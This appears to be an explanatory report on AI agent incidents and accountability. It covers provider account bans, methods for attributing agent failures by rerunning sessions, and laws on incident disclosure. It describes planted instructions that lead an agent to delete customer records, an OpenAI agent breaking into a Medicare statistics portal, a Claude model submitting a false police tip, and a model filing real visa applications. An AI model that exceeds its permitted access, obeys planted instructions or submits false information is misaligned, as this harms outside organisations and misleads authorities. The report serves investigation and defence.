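In October 2026, a security researcher known as log4j reported that OpenAI had disabled his account for "Cyber Abuse". Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* reports that he had written about taking control of his own Samsung television to see what data it collected, and that he denied using OpenAI's services to find or exploit vulnerabilities. In what appears to be the same case, the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised.

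More complaints followed in November. A $200-a-month ChatGPT subscriber said OpenAI had suspended his account over a supposed link to another closed account, which he denied ever using. According to IT之家's *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃*, OpenAI rejected his appeal in about an hour. In *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), another customer reported two rejections, one after about a minute. A person could hardly reconsider the evidence that quickly. Still, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of these suspensions were mistakes, since people who break the rules also complain.

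OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over suspected copying. At this scale, even a low error rate affects many people. If OpenAI suspended 20,000 accounts in a week and was wrong about 1% of them (invented figures), 200 legitimate customers would lose access. Some of the people who complained in November had also lost notes and years of conversations. Providers could reduce the damage by giving a specific reason for each suspension, having a person review each appeal, and letting suspended customers download their own data when that is safe.

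### Identity checks

Providers can make tracing easier by asking for more proof of identity, but this also affects people who have done nothing wrong.

| Check | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on paid accounts per device or payment card | Makes a large pool of false accounts harder to run | Blocks some families and offices that share a device or card |
| Identity document after a warning sign | Gives investigators a name for suspicious accounts | Affects people whom the software flagged by mistake |
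| Identity document for everyone | Links almost every account to a named person | Ends anonymous use, excludes people without documents, and creates a store of documents that thieves could target |
| Approval for high-risk uses | Lets the provider check a person's employer and purpose first | Delays legitimate work and may favour well-known institutions |

Machine Heart reports that OpenAI introduced the first kind of limit around November 2, and that OpenAI's new usage policies, due to take effect on November 20, require companies that resell or pass on access to its models to get approval. Anthropic uses the second kind of check. It can require identification when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that don't provide it.

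Anthropic also argues for the fourth kind in advanced biology, because someone developing a medicine and someone developing a weapon can send the same request, and the text alone often doesn't show which person sent it. Requiring approval for the riskiest uses, along with checks after a warning sign, seems better than demanding documents from everyone. People who want the most dangerous help would have to meet the strictest requirements, while someone who only wants to edit a letter could stay anonymous.

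An identity check doesn't prove who is using an account. Anthropic describes criminals who automated the process of passing identity checks on trading and shopping sites and kept the approved accounts for later use. They also tricked people into completing real checks and then took over the verified sessions. An investigator who finds a verified name should contact that person before accusing them, because they may be another victim.

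## Finding which agent, instruction or input caused an action

An investigator may know which agent deleted the customer records, and on whose account, and still not know why. The agent that takes the final action is often only carrying out an earlier decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because the agent made the decision one step earlier.

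The cause can also lie far outside the session. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) divides a failure into five stages: its origin, the moment it takes effect, the first visible departure from the task, the later symptoms and the final result. At the invented company, these might be a colleague writing the note, the clean-up agent reading it, the agent adding live customers to its deletions, orders disappearing, and a customer calling. Staff learn of the customer's call first and have to work backwards to the note.

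### Five possible causes of the deletions

Suppose the first agent told the clean-up agent to remove "duplicate and outdated" customers, although the employee had mentioned only duplicates. The company then has at least five possible causes to consider.

| Candidate | How it could have contributed | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | It didn't say what to do with customers who have no duplicate | Add a sentence telling the agents to keep them |
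| The first agent's delegation | It added "outdated" to the task | Limit the delegation to duplicates |
| The note in the customer file | It described live accounts as obsolete | Replace it with harmless text of the same length |
| The model's judgement | The model treated a note in a file as a reason to delete customers | Use a different model |
| The excessive permission | The service account could delete any customer | Let the database delete only records with a surviving match |

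Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a person labelling a finished transcript can't tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They say anyone who blames part of an agent's history should restore the agent to that point, change only that part, and run it again.

### Testing a cause by rerunning the session

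At the invented company, the test would work like this:

1. Investigators use the trace to put the steps in order and mark where each input entered. The delegation entered when the clean-up agent started, and the note when it opened customer file 70213.
2. They restore the session and a copy of the database to a point just before the input they want to test. They replace the real tools with harmless imitations.
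3. They change one element and let the agents continue.
4. They repeat this many times, and do the same number of reruns with nothing changed.
5. They compare how often the agent deletes live customers.

With invented counts, the results might be:

| Change | Reruns that deleted live customers |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 |
| Clearer request from the employee | 12 of 20 |
| Delegation limited to duplicates | 5 of 20 |
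| Note replaced | 2 of 20 |
| Different model | 4 of 20 |
| Narrower permission | 0 of 20 |

The note clearly mattered. If it had made no difference, a gap as large as 14 against 2 would arise by chance only about once in 4,000 such comparisons. The employee's wording made little difference, but 20 reruns are too few to rule out a modest effect. Replacing the model reduced the deletions, though this doesn't show which of the many differences between the two models was responsible. The narrower permission affected the damage but not the agent's decision. The agent might still have asked to delete live customers in 14 reruns, with the database refusing every time.

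With fewer reruns, the company could easily mistake luck for a cause. Even if the note had no effect, a gap as large as 4 deletions in 5 reruns with the note and 1 in 5 without it would arise by chance about 20% of the time.

The unchanged reruns are essential because an agent may by chance behave differently after a restart. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office at a random step and had the agent repeat its original action. The agent then completed the task 27.7% of the time. Without unchanged reruns for comparison, an investigator who had changed something at that step might have credited the change with those successes.

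Investigators also need to compare a restored session with the original run, because restored copies can agree with one another and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of 24 test states, using a fixed program in place of a model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail, and restoring that position removed every difference.

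Even after an accurate restoration, one change can quickly make a run diverge from the original. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test that removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action from its list of options. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time. The clearest comparison is therefore between the agent's first decisions after the change. For the deletions, investigators could record what the agent proposes immediately after reading the note and how the whole run ends.

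### Causes that work together

The invented results suggest that both the note and the broad delegation mattered. To find out how they interact, investigators need to change them together as well:

| | Note present | Note replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Broad delegation | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Delegation limited to duplicates | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Replacing the note prevents 12 of the 14 deletions, and limiting the delegation prevents 9. These add up to more than 14 because many of the deletions needed both causes.

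Shah divides such an effect among its causes using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could appear. The note adds 5 deletions if it comes first and 12 if the broad delegation is already there, an average of 8.5. The delegation adds 2 or 9, an average of 5.5, and the two averages add up to 14. The averages measure each cause's contribution in these reruns, not how much blame anyone deserves. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial cases with known causes, where it gave two equally important steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45.

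Reruns can also make an irrelevant step look important. When a run restarts from an early step, the agent makes every later decision again, including the one that mattered, and any of them may turn out differently. To avoid this, Shah proposes looking for the latest step at which making the decision again still changes the outcome.

Sometimes several corrections would each have prevented a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that more than one step may meet the usual test for a decisive error. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent sent a customer a faulty e-mail about compensation. Correcting the e-mail at step 43 led to success in 4 or 5 of 5 reruns, depending on which model wrote the correction. Making the agent look up a particular order at step 34 led to success in 3 of 5. Another model's correction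 at step 42 reduced the successes from 3 of 5 reruns with the original action to none.

Some methods make it too easy for a step to count as a cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives a step the full score if at least one of several proposed replacements turns failure into success. If an agent would succeed in 20% of reruns anyway, five useless replacements would have a 67% chance of producing at least one success.

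### How well models find the mistake in a log

Reruns take time and require a working copy of the system, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the mistake by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, with the agent and step responsible for each labelled by people. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which correcting one action would have turned failure into success. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

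Some later work uses the same data. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better step accuracy than methods based on language models, in 79% less time than the fastest of them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in at least 21% of the 184 failures, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause because the logs contained only the agents' outputs, not their inputs.

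Chen and colleagues therefore collected 220 new failures with complete logs. Their main method identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. These figures rose to 66.7% and 33.3% when the method could also rerun the system. They can't be fairly compared with the 2025 results because the data differ. However, a separate test showed that the fuller logs helped, as the same method's step accuracy fell to about 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. All these figures assume that the method is given the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator may not have.

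*Who&When Pro* also uses a new set of 12,326 failures, which researchers created by inserting an error into a successful run. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only errors that changed the outcome from success to failure. This makes the labels more reliable, but the benchmark can't measure how well a model would diagnose a failure that needed two causes.

High scores on such tests can be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three general-purpose models on 311 of the *Who&When Pro* failures, and they identified the right step in 56% to 59% of cases. A simple word-based classifier that read each step separately identified it in all 311, because the inserted errors had recognisable wording. In all but one case, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by between 31 and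 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always blames the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. In their own customer-service tests, most agents had given up while the task was still possible. Replay could confirm which action made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures, and for those, blaming the last step did little better than chance. Deleting live customers is this kind of harmful action, so accuracy on tests where most agents gave up is weak evidence of how well a model would explain it.

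Canale and Soulis test a model's diagnosis without using labels. They ask the model to replace one action in a failed run, then measure how much more often the agent succeeds than in unchanged reruns. On 62 new failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. When one of the models made a second diagnosis, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. Investigators can therefore use a model to suggest which steps to test, but shouldn't treat its answer as a finding.

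### User instruction, planted instruction or the model's own choice

The company also needs to know whether anyone told the agent to delete live customers. The answer affects whether the event counts as a control incident, because the October practices exclude actions that an adversary directed.

*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against planted instructions, uses a method that could also help investigators. It repeats an agent's decision in four versions, with the user's request either intact or masked and the content from tools either intact or cleaned. It counts how often each version proposes the same action, without carrying any of them out. If the clean-up agent still proposed deleting live customers when the request was masked, but stopped doing so once investigators had cleaned the file, the note in the file would probably be the source.

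| Explanation | What reruns would show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it | The action recurs with cleaned tool content, but stops when the request changes | The exact request, and proof of who sent it |
| Someone planted an instruction | The action recurs with the request masked, but stops when investigators clean the outside text | Who wrote the text, when, and whether they meant an agent to follow it |
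| The model chose it uninstructed | The action recurs with cleaned content, although nothing in the request asks for it | A search of the system prompt, memory and training for another source |

The results may not match any one row exactly. For example, the clean-up agent might do nothing when the request is masked, because the note affected it only while it was looking for customers to delete.

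An uninstructed choice is the hardest cause to establish because investigators have to rule out every other source. They may have missed an instruction in the agent's memory. If someone trained a backdoor into the model, the instruction would be in the weights, and cleaning the session's text wouldn't remove it. The reruns could then look the same as those of a model that had developed the tendency by accident.

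Reruns also can't show whether a note came from an attacker or a careless colleague, since the same words would have the same effect. Investigators shouldn't rely on whether an action seems to fit the user's task, either. *AttriGuard* (2026) warns that judgements based on plausibility are easy to manipulate, and an attacker can word a planted instruction to sound like routine maintenance.

*AgentTracer* (2026) starts from a suspicious event in the log, such as the deletion of a credentials file, and determines whether a planted instruction led to it. If so, it looks for the page containing the instruction and the tool call that fetched it. It also points out that removal tests can mislead, because removing legitimate material can change the action too. For example, if investigators removed the whole customer list, the deletions would stop even though the list wasn't at fault.

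Changing as little text as possible helps isolate the cause of an action. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces a model's answer to the documents it retrieved by testing large blocks of text, then sentences, then shorter passages. It reports the passage that best explains the answer separately from the smallest passage whose removal disrupts the poisoned behaviour, and the two can differ. In the deletions, a sentence defining "obsolete" might best explain the agent's decision, while removing the words "can be deleted" might be enough to prevent that decision.

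Investigators can reduce random variation by controlling how the model's output is sampled. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes recording the random values used to generate a model's original output and reusing them with a different request. This estimates what the agent would have done in that particular run, rather than how it usually behaves. A provider could do this for its own model, but most customers of a hosted model have no access to those values.

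### Cause and responsibility

Knowing what caused the deletions doesn't establish who is responsible for them. Replacing the note prevented most of the deletions in the invented reruns, but if a colleague wrote it years ago for his own use, he may have done nothing wrong. A company can also fail in a duty without causing any deletions, for example by losing records it had promised to keep.

Several parties may have failed in different ways:

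| Party | What it controls | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | How the model treats instructions in files, and what customers know about its weaknesses | It knew the model often followed such notes and didn't warn customers |
| Deployer | Accounts, permissions, tests and monitoring | It let several agents share an account that could delete any customer |
| User | The wording of the request, and any approval | The employee approved a list of deletions without reading it |

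Even the benchmarks involve judgements about what each agent was supposed to do. If one agent makes a mistake that another was supposed to catch, Chen and colleagues blame the agent that failed to catch it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the earlier mistake could be the decisive one. If the first agent was supposed to check the list of deletions, applying the two rules could mean blaming different agents for the same failure.

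There is a good case for assigning responsibility according to who controlled the risk, because they can prevent it from happening again. Here that would mostly be the company, which could have limited the database permission without waiting for a better model. In the invented reruns, this limit stopped every deletion. The provider's share would be larger if it had changed the model without telling customers. The employee had little control over the permission or the model, so holding the employee responsible would do little to prevent another incident.

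The objection is that control is usually divided, and the person harmed may have to work out who controlled what. A customer whose order disappeared might face the company, the firm that built the agent, the model's provider and a cloud service, each with a reason to blame another. These businesses also hold the evidence. Executive Gov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted audit rights in contracts. Those rights would help the company investigate its suppliers, but the customer isn't a party to those contracts.

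The business that the customer dealt with could compensate them first, then recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. The customer would no longer have to understand the whole system. However, a small deployer might bear the full loss if its contract with a large provider limits what it can recover. The arrangement also wouldn't cover someone harmed by a stranger's agent, as Hugging Face was. That victim would most naturally claim first from the agent's operator, if they can identify it.

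An independent investigator could help when the firms disagree about the facts. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. Such a board might have examined the Hugging Face intrusion, but it probably wouldn't investigate the deletion of 400 customer records.

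## Telling those affected and reporting to authorities

People affected by an incident usually need to hear about it before investigators have finished, whoever turns out to be responsible. The invented company needs separate notices for customers with missing orders, possibly for a regulator, and for other businesses that could learn from the incident. A warning should go out within hours or days so that people can protect themselves. If a law requires a report to an authority, the report has to meet the legal deadline. A public account can wait until the facts are firmer and the weakness is fixed.

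| Notice | What it needs | What may still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to those affected | What happened and when, which systems or records it involved, what to do now, and a person to contact | The cause, and whether the agent did anything else |
| Report to an authority | The date, the harm, the AI system involved, the steps taken so far, and why the event meets the legal definition | Whether the AI system caused the harm, and how many people it affected |
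| Public account | The sequence of events, the root cause, the exact model and version, and any corrections to earlier statements | How many similar events nobody has noticed |

A warning should contain whatever its reader can act on. The company's customers need to know that it deleted their accounts by mistake and that they should check their orders. They don't need to know about the note in the file. An organisation that someone else's agent has broken into needs more technical detail, such as exact times, network addresses and account names, so it can search its logs.

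An organization that sends an early notice may have to correct it later. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describing the post as its current understanding and promising to update it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first automated search had missed a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. By then it had widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases.

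Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July the company emphasised the faulty test environment. In September it also described two recurring problems in the models' behaviour: they tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic was still right to publish in July, because other developers could start checking their own records. An early notice should separate what the sender has confirmed from what it suspects, and give a date for the next update.

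### The Services Australia breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages, tabled in the Australian parliament in November, show what happened next. This timeline draws mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the dates are in Australian time.

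| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the e-mail during a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability and report the incident to the national cyber security centre | 88 |
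| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard by this date | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

TechRadar and others put the delay before OpenAI's notice at 84 days. That is the count from June 18, the U.S. date of the break-in, to September 10, the Australian date of the e-mail. Using the same country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

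After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past test and training runs and found the break-in. It told the agency at least 29 days later. Albanese called the delay "way too long", and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

OpenAI's e-mail contained most of what a warning needs. It described the weakness and listed what the model had done, including reading parts of internal program files and creating a small test file on the server. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

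But OpenAI sent the e-mail to an inbox for security tips from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Services Australia treated it as one, and its staff spent September 14 and 15 checking that the weakness was real. Its security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". If OpenAI had written in the first line that its agent had broken into a Medicare system in June, ministers would probably have heard sooner. OpenAI could also have telephoned the national cyber security centre. Services Australia is also partly to blame, since nobody read the e-mail for almost 36 hours. TechRadar advises organisations to make sure that AI developers can find the right contact before anything goes wrong.

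OpenAI couldn't check its findings against the agency's own logs, so the government began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The delay could have made the investigation harder, because an organisation that kept its logs for the typical 90 days would have had two days left when it confirmed the vulnerability. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time logs kept for 90 days would have been gone.

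The public account also became more detailed. In September, officials said the agent might have interacted with three other government websites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those interactions appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles may have been right about what the agent obtained, but the failed attempt deserves to be recorded as a near-miss.

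The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI says the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. Even so, the government set up a taskforce and decided to move the data to a better-protected site. Information Age reports that the breach strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

### The false police tip and the visa applications

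At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report on the incident. The model was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. In the tip, it said it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

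Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and stopped the automated test. It told the police nine days after that, on October 7. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police site had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police found no sign of a break-in, but called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

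The spam filter prevented wasted work and possibly worse, such as officers questioning someone who happened to fit the description. It also meant nobody at the police department had a reason to ask where the tip came from. Like Services Australia, the department depended on the developer to discover the incident.

Anthropic found a similar problem involving the US State Department. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

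Anthropic published its report on these and other incidents on October 9. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the company had notified each agency but did not name the outside organisations because some had asked it not to. A month earlier, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts had found only four break-ins. Submitting a public form isn't a break-in, so a search for unauthorised access could easily have missed the tip and the applications.

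### How long companies take to disclose

Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of October 30, the ledger held 59 incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases and the exact model and version in 12%.

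These are one vendor's selection of public cases, so they can't show how long companies usually take. They leave out incidents that companies never disclosed, as well as recent ones that companies will disclose later. The median is shorter than it would be if Manifold could wait for those later disclosures. It also combines the time a company took to discover an incident with the time it then took to disclose it. Philadelphia spent most of its 81 days discovering the incident. More than a third of Services Australia's 83 days came after OpenAI had documented the break-in.

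The low share naming an exact model matters to other customers because a company that uses the same model needs the version to decide whether to pause its own agents. It also needs to know whether the cause was the model, the harness or a bad permission. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggests starting from CVEs, the standard public records of software vulnerabilities, though he acknowledges that they don't fit agents exactly. A CVE describes a flaw in a product, while an agent's incident may depend on a combination of prompt, tool and web page that occurred only once.

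### Legal duties to report

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents, but they cover different events and set different deadlines.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system | The market surveillance authority in the member state where it happened | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products |
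| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Underlying legal duty since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
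| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
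| US agencies' October practices | A control incident or near-miss | AI centres at NIST and the National Security Agency | None | Voluntary since October 16, 2026 |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products, but they have been postponed. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until the new dates.

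Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report and finish it later. While investigating, the provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in ways that could affect later study of the cause. A provider that wants to roll back a faulty version should therefore save a copy of that version first.

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and they can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, companies provide updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. This schedule suits agent incidents because the harm is often clear weeks before the cause is.

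California's definition is much narrower. It covers loss of control of a frontier model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, if any of these causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

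All the statutory deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, not from when it happens. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that this is the main policy problem, because finding out can be so expensive. A 72-hour deadline starting on September 28 would have shortened the Philadelphia police's 81-day wait by only six days. In the Australian case, the notice would have come 26 days earlier under a 72-hour deadline starting on August 12, and 14 days earlier under a 15-day deadline starting the same day.

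A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that never searches its old transcripts has nothing to report. Lawmakers could require developers to review their agents' records at fixed intervals, so that developers couldn't delay reporting indefinitely by not looking.

The legally binding duties in the table also require reporting to authorities, not to the organisation or person harmed. Whether a victim is told depends on other laws, a contract, or the developer's goodwill. Under the GDPR, for example, the company responsible for personal data must tell the data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. "Breach" includes accidental loss or destruction, so the invented company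 might have to report its 400 deletions even though nobody stole anything. If it restored every record the same day and no order went astray, it probably would not have to.

### The White House reporting order

Soon after Anthropic's October disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force, a group of US federal officials that Trump set up to oversee AI, told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair the harm. The group called this "not optional" in its statement, quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

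The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, and it didn't define an incident, so it is unclear whether one unwanted form would count. Hoefer reports that the group then put the Pentagon official Emil Michael in charge of designing a reporting process, one day before the three agencies published practices under which most of this reporting is voluntary. National Law Review notes that, under those practices, companies should meet any legal reporting duties first and may then share further details with the AI centres.

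By November the group was trying to make reporting less risky for companies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing a Bloomberg report, says officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. The officials feared that existing enforcement policies discouraged companies from sharing important information. Michael was still working on the reporting protocols with the companies.

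### Reasons to wait

Companies have legitimate reasons to delay a public account. Most of them are weak reasons for delaying a private warning.

Incomplete facts can mislead people, as the early accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion did. But an affected organisation can do useful work with very little information. If OpenAI had sent just the time of the break-in and the name of the system, Services Australia could have checked its portal and saved its logs in August.

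An unfixed vulnerability is a stronger reason to delay a public announcement, because a detailed description could help someone else exploit it. The Medicare portal was an old system, and staff needed time to secure it. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The two sides could have agreed on a publication date when OpenAI first made contact, with an earlier date if anyone else began exploiting the weakness. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity company Trulioo, told IT Brew that the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long the company needs to fix the weakness. He said 70 days is too long.

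Privacy affects what a company publishes more than when it publishes. A full transcript may contain customers' data or stolen passwords, and victims may not want to be named. Keeping them anonymous conflicts with the Super Intelligence Force's demand for "immediate and full transparency" to the public as well as to the organisations involved. Anthropic's compromise was to describe the behaviour without naming the victims. This seems reasonable, since other developers can learn from the behaviour without knowing which agency received the form. The agencies can identify themselves if they want to, as the Philadelphia police did.

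Fear of legal action is the hardest objection to answer, because an honest report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, though OpenAI says the case has no merit. On November 5, the Justice Department announced a group to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. One part of the government could therefore promise a company leniency while another prepares to prosecute it.

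National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege may protect the findings. This is sensible for a company's defence, but it could leave victims without the facts they need. The company can limit this conflict by giving victims a plain record of what its agent did, with times and log entries, and keeping its lawyers' opinions about fault separate.

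It makes sense to protect companies that report promptly, but only from penalties for discovering an accident late. Victims should still be able to claim for the damage, since they had no say in the test. A company that knew about an incident and said nothing for months should not get the protection.

### Incidents that fall between the laws

The visa applications and the false police tip would probably not have triggered any of the AI laws in the table. Nobody died or suffered serious harm, the models were not in high-risk systems, and neither event was close to a catastrophe. The Medicare break-in is a less certain case. It caused no injury, so it falls outside California's definition. It might count as a cybersecurity breach under the EU code, although it involved an internal agent and a government portal in Australia, and the files were not sensitive. Australia's data breach scheme protects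 personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed any.

The laws mostly don't cover near-misses either. A company may learn more from ten blocked attempts to delete live records than from one that succeeded, but it usually has no duty to tell anyone about the blocked ones.

Many organisations that use agents are also outside the laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models. If the invented company's clean-up agent deleted a supplier's records instead of the company's own, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require the company to tell anybody. It might still have a duty to do so under a contract with the supplier, or under data protection law if the records were about people.

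OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web. The requirement would cover the Medicare break-in, but not the false tip or the visa applications, because the models used forms that were open to anyone. The Next Web also reports that researchers later accused OpenAI's agents of using at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. A rule would therefore also need some way to check that companies comply.

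It would be better to warn outsiders about any uninstructed action that changes their systems, obtains restricted data or sends false information, even if it causes no serious harm. The threshold for reporting to an authority could stay higher. Warning outsiders this readily would produce many minor notices, and some recipients would ignore them. But a notice to the Philadelphia police would have taken only a few lines, and they could have deleted the tip and checked for others.
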